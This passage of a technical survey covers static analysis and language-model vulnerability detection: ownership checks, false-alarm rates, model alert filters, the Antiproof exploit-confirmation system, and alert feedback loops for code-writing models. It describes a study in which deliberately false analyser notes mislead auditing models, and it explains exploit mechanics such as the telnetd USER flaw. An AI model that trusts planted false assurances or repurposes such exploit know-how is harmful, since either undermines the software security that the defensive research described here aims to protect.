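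Li and colleagues give this kind of flaw and prototype pollution as examples of misses caused by types. But MoCQ missed only three test flaws of those two kinds, so at least 28 of the 31 type-related misses were of other kinds. Of the 74 total misses, 57 were in C, C++ and Java. Without a breakdown of causes by language, it's unclear which front end most needs better types.

None of the 12 kinds of flaw in the test was a missing permission check, so the breakdown does not measure how often a checker misses a flaw because the necessary information is outside the code.

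### The missing ownership check

The parameterised query stops SQL injection in the invoice handler, but any logged-in customer can still open any invoice. Nothing dangerous flows anywhere. The user sends an ordinary invoice number, and the database returns an ordinary invoice. The flaw is that a step is missing, and two changed lines would supply it:

```python
 7      sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = %s AND customer_id = %s"
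 9      cursor.execute(sql, (invoice_id, current_user.id))
```

A taint rule can't describe this flaw, but a rule can also look for something that is absent. In the simplified logic used earlier for CodeQL, such a rule might be:

```
owner_column(invoices, customer_id)

alert(q) if reads(q, table)
        and row_chosen_by_request(q)
        and owner_column(table, column)
        and not limited_to_caller(q, column)
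```

The checker can get `reads` from the SQL text and `row_chosen_by_request` from the data flow between the request and the invoice number. A query counts as `limited_to_caller` if it compares the owner column with a value from `current_user`. The rule should also accept code that fetches the invoice first and ends the request if the owner is someone else, as long as every path to the response includes this check. The rule flags the parameterised version but not the corrected one.

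The first line is different because it states a policy that nothing in the handler implies. If the table were `products`, the same code could be a correct product page. If employees of one company share their invoices, the column should be `company_id`, and the corrected handler would lock out people who are entitled to see them. Accountants may need access to every invoice. Someone has to tell the rule writer which policy applies.

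According to *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a sufficient check must concern both the logged-in caller and the object the program is about to access, and it must end the request if it fails. It must also be strong enough for the requested action, since permission to read an invoice doesn't include permission to delete it. In the paper's system, FLINT, a model lists the data each endpoint accesses and cites the checks that protect it. An ordinary program then verifies those checks by tracing where each value comes from.

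FLINT found 112 previously unknown access-control flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications, and the researchers confirmed each one with a working attack. In only 40 of these cases did the code have no check at all. In another 41, the program checked the wrong object. For example, one business-intelligence platform tested whether the caller could delete an access token, but it used the caller's user ID as the token's owner instead of the stored owner's ID, so every caller passed. A rule that only looked for a permission check would have missed this flaw.

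Yang, Kang and colleagues also compared checkers on 69 endpoints, each before and after a public fix. CodeQL's access-control queries flagged none of the flawed versions they ran on. Semgrep's rules flagged 17% of the flawed versions and 16% of the fixed ones, so they barely distinguished the two. CodeQL's result is due more to missing rules than to a limit of its graph, because none of the queries tested covered ownership of individual objects.

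FLINT flagged 85% of the flawed versions and 27% of the fixed ones, even though its developers had used the same endpoints while building it. Because it has no policy for each application, it requires a check whenever a request selects the object, which causes false alarms about data that is meant to be public. The researchers read FLINT's 24 most confident findings on five whole applications, and five of those findings were about access that the application allowed by design.

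### Inferring the policy from the project

Other parts of a project may reveal the policy. If the handlers that edit and delete invoices both check the owner, the one that displays them probably should too. FLINT makes this comparison when at least two other endpoints protect the same type of object more strictly. It found a flaw this way in a Mattermost plugin, which required users to own a comment to edit or delete it but not to restore it. But the comparison adds little overall. In a test with 41 known flaws, it found only one that the rest of FLINT had missed.

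Comments and documentation can also help. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write access policies for 228 projects without seeing the developers' own policies. In one project, a bookstore, the documentation said that publishers could view their own books, and the code showed that a book's owner was the publisher who had added it. A comment elsewhere allowed one publisher to see a particular book that belonged to another, an exception no one could have guessed from the general rule.

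Different models then used the same evidence to write test requests, each with the expected decision. The policies gave the expected decision in 76% to 99.6% of the tests, depending mainly on the policy language. Human reviewers judged 92% to 97% of a sample of the tests correct. These are good results, but every project already had a policy in a dedicated language, so its developers had at least thought about access. Mostofa and colleagues also warn that the policy and the tests may share errors because they come from the same evidence.

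Agents do much worse when they have to discover the flaw themselves. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 132 business-logic flaws in running applications with disguised names. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of attempts. In 35% of all failed attempts, the agent did not work out what each user should not be allowed to do. For example, a read-only collaborator on the code-hosting platform Gitea could obtain an unpublished release. GPT-5.4 reported four other real defects in Gitea but never recognised that this user shouldn't have access to the release.

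A rule writer may do better than these agents, which had 20 minutes and $5 per attempt and saw the source code in only half of the attempts. With the source code, their average success rate rose from 11% to 18%. But *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) also suggests that reconstructing the intended policy is the hardest part of repairing access control flaws, even when the flaw is already known.

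If a model generated the whole project without ownership checks, their absence looks intentional. No invoice handler checks ownership, so comparing the handlers reveals nothing unusual. A model that reads the code could reasonably conclude that all customers share all invoices, and tests based on the same code would support that conclusion.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* gives some idea of how common the two situations are. The study examined 1,186 flaws in 200 deployed applications built by coding agents. It traces 110 of them (9.3%) to a protection the agent applied in some places but not others. In one application, the agent added an API-key check for new routes and left 11 older handlers unprotected. Comparing handlers could expose a flaw like that. But 658 of the flaws (55.5%) broke a security requirement that the user's request didn't state explicitly.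 Some of those projects may meet the requirement elsewhere in their code, but the study doesn't report how many.

For generated code, the prompts may be another source of policy for the auditor. The security company Tenzai had five coding agents build the same three applications. According to its talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026), the agents struggled with complex authorization "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts". An auditor with those prompts could have used them to write rules for the policy that the code failed to follow.

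Prompts often omit requirements. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that Tenzai's omitted the requirement that the quantity in a shop order be positive, and four of the five agents allowed negative orders. A graph rule can easily require a comparison with zero before the program stores an order, but somebody has to think of the requirement first. The person who commissioned the application is usually the right one to ask about such requirements.

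Even when a policy states a condition, a model can leave it out of the code. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), 60% of the ownership-based policies written by the baseline lacked the ownership condition. A reviewer should therefore test an ownership rule on a handler that checks the owner, one that doesn't, and one that checks the wrong person.

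### Configuration, cryptography, timing and other services

**Configuration.** A graph rule can detect a dangerous setting if the setting is in the code. `app.run(debug=True)` is easy to match, but an administrator can also turn on Flask's debug mode through an environment variable set outside the code. CVE-2025-48757 concerns websites generated by Lovable, a platform that builds applications from prompts. Their databases had inadequate rules about which rows each user could read, so attackers could access other people's data without logging in. A checker could examine these access rules if they were in a project file, but not if they existed only in the database.

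Missing protections raise the same difficulty. Tenzai's agents almost never limited the number of login attempts. A rule can flag a login route without a limit, but a server in front of the application may already impose one. Sometimes the correct setting depends on where the program runs. Semgrep has a rule against servers that listen on all network addresses. But the tasks in one benchmark used by Lunghi and colleagues require servers to do this, because the tests have to reach a server inside a container.

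**Weak cryptography.** A rule can find a call to MD5, an outdated hash function, but MD5 is harmless for naming files in a cache and dangerous for storing passwords, so the rule needs to follow data from a password field to the hash. One of the 200 applications passed login tokens through a function called `encrypt` before storing them in the browser, but the function only converted them to base64, which anyone can reverse. A rule can catch this by accepting only listed encryption functions instead of treating any function called `encrypt` as a sanitizer. Such rules could also find weak random numbers and fast password hashes, which Bandit and Semgrep missed in Pourleyli and colleagues' test.

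**Timing.** Suppose the shop accepts each coupon once:

```python
if not coupon.used:
    apply_discount(order)
    coupon.used = True
```

If a program checks that a coupon is unused and then marks it as used, two simultaneous requests can both pass the check before either marks the coupon. The control-flow graph shows the order of steps within one request, not how two requests interleave. A rule can still look for code that checks a stored value and then changes it without a lock or a database transaction. Such a rule would find this example, but whether a transaction prevents the problem can depend on the database's settings. The rule is better for finding places to test than for showing that a flaw exists.

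**Interactions between services.** A graph usually covers one program. If the web server puts an invoice number on a queue and a separate billing service builds an SQL command from it, neither program's graph contains the whole path. The rule for the billing service can treat everything from the queue as untrusted. The checker then reports the flaw, but it also flags values that the web server has already validated. To avoid those false alarms, the auditor has to know which services can write to the queue and what they check. A similar gap exists within a single application when one request stores a value and a later request reads it, and FLINT's guarantee excludes such flows.

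### The commonest flaws in model-written applications

The study of 200 deployed applications sorts its 1,186 flaws into the categories of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The six largest are:

| Category | Share of flaws | Applications affected | Can a graph rule express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 28.6% | 64.0% | usually, once someone states the policy |
| Injection | 16.8% | 54.0% | yes, as a flow from a source to a sink |
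| Authentication | 14.8% | 51.5% | partly, for example a login that never checks the password |
| Cryptography | 9.4% | 36.5% | often, if the purpose of the data is clear |
| Misconfiguration | 9.1% | 36.5% | only for settings in the code |
| Supply chain | 6.2% | 28.0% | rarely; most need a list of vulnerable library versions or a search for exposed secrets |

Injection, the category that suits taint rules best, accounts for only about a sixth of the flaws. But the categories are broad, and taint rules can also catch some flaws in the others, such as path traversal, which OWASP counts as an access-control flaw.

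The ranking also depends on how the researchers looked for flaws. AI agents proposed possible flaws, and two people accepted only those they judged exploitable in the deployed application. This method may undercount timing flaws, which are hard to demonstrate from outside the application. The applications came from users of Claude Code and Lovable, so other tools may produce a different mix of flaws.

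Tenzai's smaller test found even fewer of the flaws that taint rules usually catch. None of its 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw, because the agents consistently used parameterised queries and relied on their web frameworks' built-in protections. But all five agents introduced server-side request forgery, in which a user makes the server send requests to an address the user chooses. A taint rule can follow that address from the user's request to the server's outgoing request, but which addresses the server should be allowed to contact is again a matter of policy.

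For an application like the shop, an auditor who already has a working SQL injection rule would probably find more flaws by asking the owner which users may see and change each type of record than by refining that rule.

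## False alarms and how alerts are confirmed

Adding sources to a rule or edges to a graph helps a checker catch more flaws but usually adds false alarms too. How much they matter depends on how rare flaws are in the code. Suppose a checker examines 10,000 functions, catches 78% of the flawed ones (the recall of MoCQ's rules on unseen projects), and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones (a rate invented for this example).

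| | 1% of functions flawed | 0.1% of functions flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions | 100 | 10 |
| Real alerts | 78 | 8 |
| Sound functions | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| False alarms | 198 | 200 |
| Precision | 28% | 4% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. The number of sound functions hardly changes, so neither does the number of false alarms, while the real alerts fall by nine tenths. If p is the share of flawed functions, r the recall and f the share of sound functions wrongly flagged, then

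```
precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))
```

On a benchmark where half the functions are flawed, 97.5% of the same checker's alerts would be correct. In code where one function in a thousand is flawed, it could wrongly flag only about one sound function in 1,300 if even half its alerts were to be correct.

The value of f also changes between a benchmark and a whole repository. Firouzi and Ghafari's samples of generated code all came from tasks prone to a flaw, so even the secure samples did something risky. Most functions in an application never touch a database or a file, and a rule about SQL has nothing to match in them, so f should be lower in a whole repository. In the samples, 39% were flawed and Semgrep's precision was 52%. If recall and f stayed the same, its precision would be below 2% in code where 1% of functions are flawed. MoCQ's false discovery rate of 42% also comes from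 projects chosen because they had known flaws. To know the precision on a particular repository, an auditor has to check a sample of the alerts from it.

Checking an alert took roughly 25 minutes in two studies. Li, Jiang and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on 355 alerts, and Xiong and Zhang (2026) report in *Sifting the Noise* that 48 alerts took about 20 hours. At that speed, finding each real flaw would take about an hour and a half in the first column of the table and 11 hours in the second.

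### False alarms in 24 current projects

The 355 alerts were part of a larger comparison of 11 tools. Five were specialised detectors built around language models. Besides IRIS and KNighter, these were RepoAudit and LLMDFA, in which models trace data through the code, and INFERROI, which looks for files and other resources that a program never closes. The other six were two general coding agents and four conventional checkers. Li, Jiang and colleagues first ran each tool on the kinds of flaw it supports, from a set of 265 known flaws in C, C++ and Java. They then ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, including Jenkins and several parts of the Linux kernel, for which nobody had a list of flaws.

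For the second test, Codex judged up to 300 alerts per tool and project. It classed 5,896 of 6,442 alerts (92%) as false alarms. The researchers checked 621 of these judgements by hand and found 94% correct. The table combines results across languages and shows the specialised detectors with GPT-5.4.

| Tool | Known flaws found | Alerts judged in current code | False | Average cost and time per project |
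|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 165 of 265 | 44 | 20% | $5.38, 15 minutes |
| Claude Code | 192 of 265 | 131 | 79% | $9.67, 13 minutes |
| IRIS | 33 of 105 | 268 | 79% | $2.02, 36 minutes |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 | 829 | 85% | no model, 21 minutes |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | 345 | 86% | no model, 61 minutes |
| SpotBugs | 23 of 155 | 631 | 86% | no model, 3 minutes |
| Semgrep | 7 of 215 | 369 | 93% | no model, under a minute |
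| RepoAudit | 2 of 110 | 414 | 95% | $85.15, 3.3 hours |
| KNighter | 0 of 110 | 270 | 96% | $2.36, 1.7 hours |
| INFERROI | 33 of 50 | 352 | 96% | $12.99, 44 minutes |
| LLMDFA | 1 of 39 | 10 | 100% | $58.29, 25 hours |

Codex had a low share of false alerts, although it was also the judge. People manually checked up to five alerts judged real and five judged false per tool and project. Codex never had more than that, so they should have seen nearly all of its 44. Codex made 32 tool calls per alert, compared with 21 for Claude Code. Claude Code cost less per alert ($1.77 against $2.93), but so many of its alerts were false that each real flaw cost about $8.30, compared with $3.70 for Codex. Nobody knows how many flaws either agent missed in these projects.

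The most expensive scan, by RepoAudit with an older Claude model, cost $1,248. Conventional checkers have no model charges but can leave people far more work. CodeQL raised 6,345 alerts about unchecked null pointers in gpac, a multimedia project. According to Li, Jiang and colleagues, 4,827 of these arose because the project's developers skip the check when they know a function never returns null. Declaring those functions safe in the rule would remove thousands of false alarms.

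Across all tools, 63% of the 5,896 false alarms came from mistaking a harmless place in the code for a source, a sink or some other relevant point. Another 15% came from searches that stopped before covering enough of the surrounding functions, and 9% from overlooking a check or clean-up step. These totals depend heavily on which tools raised the most alerts. IRIS with GPT-4 produced 1,640 of the 3,734 false alarms caused by misidentified places, partly because the model had labelled `Map.put`, which only stores a value, as a sink. For CodeQL, misidentified places caused only 16% of the false alarms, while incomplete context caused 36% and paths that no real input could follow caused 20%.

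The classification also favours the most common cause, because the researchers counted an alert with both a wrong sink and an incomplete path only as a wrong sink. Even so, the contrast between IRIS and CodeQL suggests that an auditor should start by checking the labels when a model wrote them, whereas false alarms from established human-written rules more often come from how the checker follows the code.

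### Letting a model dismiss alerts

Instead of improving the rule, an auditor can have a model read each alert and dismiss those it considers false. Xiong and Zhang tested this on the Java version of the OWASP Benchmark, which has 1,415 flawed and 1,325 sound test programs. At least one of four checkers (CodeQL, Semgrep, Joern and SonarQube) flagged 98.3% of the sound programs. In simplified form, one of those programs is:

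```java
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");
map.put("keyB", userInput);
String bar = map.get("keyA");
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + bar);
```

The command contains only the constant `a_Value`, but CodeQL and Semgrep do not track which key holds which value, so they report command injection.

SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model search files and run commands, did best with Claude Sonnet 4 as its model. After it reviewed the alerts, only 6.3% of the sound programs remained flagged. In one case it calculated that a condition in the code was always true, so the user's input could never reach the database. Xiong and Zhang examined 256 cases that this agent got right and the same model got wrong when given a single prompt. In about half of them, the agent had read at least one other file.

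But the same agent also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws (22%). The losses were very uneven:

| Kind of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1% |
| Command injection | 2% |
| Cookie sent without encryption | 50% |
| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

The agent can check an injection alert by tracing whether untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation, but it often treated alerts about weak hashing or encryption as advice about good practice. An auditor could therefore use the agent to filter injection alerts but not cryptography alerts.

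If the overall rates held for the 10,000 functions with 1% flawed, the filter would leave 61 real alerts and 13 false ones. Precision would rise from 28% to 83%, but recall would fall from 78% to 61%. If 0.1% of the functions were flawed, precision after filtering would be only about 32%.

On real Java projects, the results depended strongly on the model. With GPT-5, another agent framework, OpenHands, removed 28 of 30 false alarms from CodeQL but also dismissed 12 of 18 real alerts. With DeepSeek Chat, it dismissed none of the 19 real alerts but removed only 12 of 31 false alarms. These samples are small, and one person judged whether most of the alerts were real or false.

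The best result came from 50 alerts on C and C++ code newer than the model's training data. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of 28 real alerts. Some of these alerts were about issues such as unused variables, so a "real" alert was not necessarily an exploitable flaw. When the agent could not open other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. In the main test, it typically cost about $0.15 per alert.

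*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested filters on 433 alerts from Tencent's own checker, of which 328 were false. Filters that combined a language model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real ones. The alerts covered only null pointers, out-of-bounds accesses and division by zero.

Any such filter makes the verdict depend on a learned model again. The checker still produces the same alerts every time, but the list the auditor reads may change with the model, the prompt or the run. It may also change with the information the model receives. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models flawed and repaired C and C++ functions together with notes from a static analyser, some deliberately false. A false note that a safety check existed reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points,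 compared with true notes about the same operations. A false note that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

If the rule for the shop listed the faulty `clean_id` function as a sanitizer, a filter told this as fact might accept it without reading the function. Liu and Gao had a model verify each note separately, then showed the refuted notes to the auditing model. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

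It is safer for the filter to rank alerts without deleting any, and to save its reason for each low ranking. When the reason is a fact about the code, such as that a function never returns null, a person can verify it once and add it to the rule. The checker then applies it on every later scan without calling a model.

### Searching by reachability

A filter can only remove alerts, so it cannot recover missed flaws. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that first accepts many more false alarms to miss fewer flaws, then tries to confirm each candidate by attacking a running copy of the program.

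Language models write Antiproof's rules, which Shakevsky and colleagues call detectors, from a collection of known flaws. One detector divides a repository into subsystems to keep the graphs small. Another lists the entry points where data from outsiders arrives, such as web requests. The remaining detectors each look for one kind of flaw in code that those entry points can reach. In each round of refinement, the model first tries to make the detectors catch every flaw in the collection, and only then tries to reduce false alarms. The finished set of 32 detectors covers 45 kinds of flaw.

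The detectors do not follow data from one assignment to the next. They ask only which functions can reach which others:

```
R_E = functions that can be reached from an attacker's entry points
R_S = functions from which the dangerous call can be reached
candidate if R_E ∩ R_S is not empty
```

A detector can also add missing connections to the code property graph as "virtual" nodes and edges. Shakevsky and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2026-24061, a flaw in telnetd, a program that lets people log in to a machine remotely. More than 212,000 devices on the internet were exposed to it. A remote user could set the environment variable `USER`, which telnetd passed to the login program without cleaning it. An attacker could put a command-line option in `USER` to skip the password check and gain full control of the machine.

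```
net_read  →  setenv("USER")        telnetd stores the user's text
                  ┆
                  ┆  virtual edge: same variable
                  ┆
             getenv("USER")  →  execv       telnetd starts the login program
```

CodeQL and Joern can't trace the text from `getenv` to `execv` because telnetd builds the command with an unusual memory allocator that neither has a description of. Antiproof needs only to find that the function calling `getenv` can reach `execv`, so it doesn't have to trace the text through the allocator. The virtual edge connects that function to the place where the attacker's text enters the environment variable.

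Reachability cannot show whether the program makes the text safe. Taint analysis can also get this wrong. The first fix for telnetd did not clean the variable adequately, and four weeks later another CVE described a way around that fix.

The invoice handler shows what the method gives up. It reads a web request and calls `execute`, so a detector that used reachability alone would flag both the original version and the parameterised query. Antiproof's detectors include further checks on the structure of the code to remove obvious false alarms, but many remain. On a benchmark of 66 known flaws, Shakevsky and colleagues compared reachability with Joern's ordinary data-flow search:

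| Search | Known flaws found | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Joern's data flow | 46 | 2,028 |
| Reachability with virtual edges | 64 | 32,705 |

The 18 additional flaws came with about 1,700 additional candidates each. At 25 minutes per candidate, a person would need about 700 hours to find one more flaw. At the $0.16 per candidate that Antiproof averaged in a later scan, finding one would cost about $270. Accepting this many more candidates therefore makes sense only if confirmation is automatic. The data-flow search was also much slower, and each search had a 20-minute limit, so it may have missed some flaws because it ran out of time and not because of its method.

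### Whether the benchmark flaws were held out

With GPT-5.5, the complete system found 64 of the 66 known flaws (97%). With four other models, it found between 59 and 62. Semgrep found 17 and CodeQL found 6. Agents that read the code directly, with 30 minutes per target, found 37 to 39 on average. The comparison does not include how many alerts each tool raised.

Of the 66 flaws, 46 come from BountyBench, a collection of flaws for which companies paid rewards, and the other 20 had been exploited by attackers. Shakevsky and colleagues chose those 20 from flaws published in 2025 and 2026, which is after the training data of some of the models ended. This makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data.

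The 66 benchmark flaws cannot be treated as a held-out test for the detectors. Shakevsky and colleagues collected more than 400 CVE reports from the projects in their evaluation to study common patterns. They also labelled the location of each benchmark flaw to measure recall, and refined the detectors with the aim of missing none of the labelled flaws. They describe agents and tests that check for detectors fitted too closely to one CVE or project, but they do not describe a split that kept the 66 flaws out of refinement.

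The 97% may therefore measure how well the detectors fit the flaws used to refine them. The recall of Han and colleagues' rules fell sharply on tasks that were not used to write them. Antiproof's detectors are meant to be general, so their recall would probably fall much less, but the size of the drop is unknown. The comparison with Semgrep, CodeQL and the agents is also uneven, because nobody tuned those tools on this collection. A fairer test would refine the detectors on flaws from some projects and measure recall on flaws from other projects.

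### Proof by attack

Antiproof tries to produce two kinds of evidence for a candidate flaw. One is a proof of vulnerability, a program that triggers the flaw in a copy of the software prepared to crash when the relevant security property fails. For memory errors, standard detection tools cause the crash. For other flaws, a model adds its own checks to the software, so a badly chosen check could confirm a flaw that does not exist.

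A proof of exploitability has to succeed against a realistic installation without such additions. A model writes the attack, but a small fixed program decides whether it worked. There is one such test for each thing an attacker might gain:

| Attacker's gain | What the test prepares | When it accepts the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | a random secret in a protected file | the attack returns the secret |
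| Running code | a script that would write a secret to a new file | the file appears with the secret in it |
| Writing files | a secret, which the attacker receives | the secret appears in a file on the target |
| Making the server send requests | a listener inside the test network | the listener receives the secret from the target itself |
| Skipping the login | a secret that only a request past the login can obtain | the attack returns the secret |
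| Stopping the service | a monitor on the program | the program crashes, hangs or stops responding |

A model can't pass the file test with a persuasive explanation alone, because without a working attack it would have to guess the random secret. The experiment by Pourleyli and colleagues had no such independent check. Finding an attack requires a model, but once the test has accepted the attack, anyone with the same installation can rerun it without one.

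A successful attack is good proof only if the test installation is realistic. If the installation runs with a setting that no real user would choose, the attack may succeed there and nowhere else. Models prepare the installations, and Shakevsky and colleagues review them by hand. One installation can be used to test many candidates, so reviewing the installations takes much less work than reviewing every alert.

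They used the system on 50 widely used open-source projects with 136 million lines of code:

| Stage | Number | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 17,574 | 100% |
| Proofs of vulnerability | 1,212 | 6.9% |
| Proofs of exploitability | 510 | 2.9% |

The scan cost $2,828, or about $5.50 per proof of exploitability. The share of candidates that led to a proof varied widely by project. In vLLM, which runs language models on servers, 251 candidates led to 49 proofs. In the operating system FreeBSD, 3,828 candidates led to three, and in QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, 460 led to none.

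Shakevsky and colleagues selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVE numbers by the time they published. Some are for flaws in vLLM and three similar systems that let an attacker run code on the server. The scan provides better evidence than the benchmark that the detectors can find flaws nobody had labelled. But recall can't be calculated from the scan, and several of the projects, including vLLM and MLflow, are also in the benchmark.

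### Candidates without a proof

The 17,064 candidates without a proof of exploitability are not all false alarms. A rejected proof means one attack failed against one installation. The model may have been unable to write a working attack, or may have refused to write one. Exploiting the flaw may also require special hardware or an outside login service that the test copy doesn't have, or a second flaw.

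Suppose a candidate has a probability p of being real, and the system finds a working attack for a share s of real flaws. If it never accepts a false proof, then after a failure

```
probability that the candidate is real = p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)
```

With p = 10% and s = 60%, a failure lowers the probability to about 4%. That justifies looking at other candidates first, but not deleting this one. If 1% of the 17,064 were real, there would be about 170 exploitable flaws among them.

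Some kinds of flaw have no test, so a failed proof gives no evidence about whether they are real. Antiproof has no detectors or test for cross-site scripting, where the harm occurs in another user's browser. Slow-to-notice weaknesses, such as a poor password hash, don't directly give an attacker any of the six gains. Reading another customer's invoice doesn't either, because the attacker is already logged in and never touches a protected file.

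Experts can add tests for such cases. For the shop, once someone has stated who may see which invoice, a test could create two customers, put a random secret in one customer's invoice and give the attacker the other customer's login. The test would accept any attack that returned the secret, so it would confirm both the SQL injection in the original handler and the missing ownership check that remains after the injection is fixed.

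## Returning alerts to the model that wrote the code

When an alert points to a flaw in generated code, an auditor can send the alert to the model that wrote the code and ask for a correction. The checker then runs again, and if it raises no alert, the flaw appears to be fixed. This process doesn't require a person, so it can happen before anyone has read the code.

### GitHub's practice

Since October 2025, GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has run CodeQL on the code it writes, checked new libraries for known vulnerabilities and searched for exposed passwords and keys, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*. Copilot tries to fix any problems before it finishes the pull request, the proposed change that a developer reviews. In June 2026, GitHub extended the same checks to other companies' agents on its platform, including Claude and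 Codex, according to its *Security validation for third-party coding agents*.

The checks are on by default, but a repository's administrators can switch each one off. GitHub suggests this for teams that want the agent to work faster or that already use another security product. So an auditor can't assume that CodeQL ran just because an agent wrote the code on GitHub.

GitHub groups CodeQL's standard queries into suites. In April 2026, the default suite had 496 security queries covering 169 CWEs, according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.25.3 (2026-04-30)*. The extended suite added 131 queries and 32 CWEs. GitHub's *CodeQL query suites* describes the default queries as highly precise and the additional ones as slightly less precise.

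GitHub's settings page for the agent does not name the suite that runs on newly written code. Developers can also assign an existing alert to Copilot, which edits the code, reruns CodeQL, makes further changes if necessary and then opens a pull request. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, this rerun uses the standard code-scanning suite, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert from the extended suite or a custom rule. An auditor who assigns Copilot an alert from a model-written rule has to rerun that rule separately.

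GitHub reported in June 2026 that the automatic checks had prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities. It did not say how many of the alerts were real or whether anyone had tested the fixes.

### An experiment with independent security tests

Lunghi and colleagues tested whether returning alerts makes code more secure. They used three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters. The models wrote Python programs for three benchmarks, none of which uses the guiding checkers to judge security:

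| Benchmark | Tasks | How it judges security | Alerts from the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 programming tasks | security tests | rare |
| BaxBench | 84 web applications | attacks on the running application | the most frequent one contradicts the task |
| RiskyPy | 73 tasks chosen because their solutions tend to trigger alerts | a language model | common |

The judgements on RiskyPy are the least reliable. When two experts labelled the same 50 programs as secure or insecure, they agreed on only 33. The model agreed with one expert on 37 and with the other on 36.

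Lunghi and colleagues compared five ways of revising the code:

| Method | When feedback arrives | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | during generation | after an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything below it, then adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt |
| Comment | during generation | the software goes back to the last comment that announced a step and inserts the alert there as another comment |
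| FDSP | after generation | the model turns the alerts into possible fixes and repairs the program until the checker reports nothing |
| PromSec | after generation | a trained network proposes changes to the program's structure, a model rewrites the code to match, and the checker scores the result |
| Self-Refine | after generation | the model criticises and rewrites its own code, without a checker |

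Steering and Comment run Semgrep after each new line if the unfinished program is valid Python. FDSP and PromSec use Bandit, and Lunghi and colleagues also tested FDSP with Semgrep.

Suppose Steering used the Semgrep rule for the invoice handler. The alert would appear when the model finished line 9, which calls `execute`. The software would delete that line, but the unsafe SQL text on line 7 would remain. If the model wrote the same call again, the repeated alert would make it start again from the beginning, and it could then change line 7 too. Steering allows five such interruptions per program.

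The results do not transfer directly to rules that follow data through a whole program. Bandit and the 225 Semgrep rules in the experiment mainly match local patterns. Lunghi and colleagues ruled out CodeQL because it is too slow to run after every line. Their models also worked on single files without an agent's tools, so unlike Copilot, they could not explore a project or run its tests.

### What the alerts revealed

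Feedback can help only with flaws the checker reports. On SecEvalPlus, between 62.0% and 87.3% of working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. The checkers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those insecure programs, so even a perfect fix for every flagged program would have left more than 94% of the insecure ones unchanged.

The checkers flagged far more code on RiskyPy, but they flagged secure and insecure programs at similar rates. For DeepSeek, 47.6% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all its working programs. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of DeepSeek's flagged applications and 41.0% of all its working ones, so an alert gave the model no useful evidence that its application was insecure.

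### The best result and its cost

The largest gains came from DeepSeek on RiskyPy:

| Method | Works | Judged secure | Works and judged secure | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1× | 1× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× | 9.6× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8× | 8.0× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3× | 18.0× |

Steering came close to FDSP with less than a fifth of the tokens, but it took slightly longer because it ran Semgrep after every line. Across all models and benchmarks, Steering and Comment used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as generating a program without feedback, while the repair loops used up to 24.1 times as many.

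Self-Refine improved the code almost as much without any checker. Much of the gain may therefore come from having the model review the code for security, with the alerts mainly making that review more efficient. All three methods also broke some programs, and Steering reduced the share that worked by 14 percentage points.

Neither Qwen model improved significantly on any benchmark. They did best with alerts that needed only a small substitution, such as replacing Python's XML parser with a safer one. They did badly when they had to restructure the program to remove `eval`, a function that runs text as code. By Lunghi and colleagues' count, the larger Qwen model solved 2 of 63 `eval` cases and broke 23, while DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 and broke none.

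That count understates how many programs Steering breaks. It assigns each case to the first category that fits, starting with "did nothing", which includes every program that was already secure without feedback. So if Steering breaks a secure program, the count doesn't record it as broken. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek's working programs fell from about 211 to 180 over three runs, but the count includes only about 14 broken cases. Auditors should check that the whole program still works before relying on the scores for individual rules.

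### Following an alert against the task

Semgrep's rule against listening on all network addresses conflicts with the tasks in BaxBench. Steering told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. Lunghi and colleagues call this "overcompliance".

With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that were successfully attacked fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. With FDSP and Bandit, no attack on DeepSeek's applications succeeded, because only 2.4% of the applications still worked.

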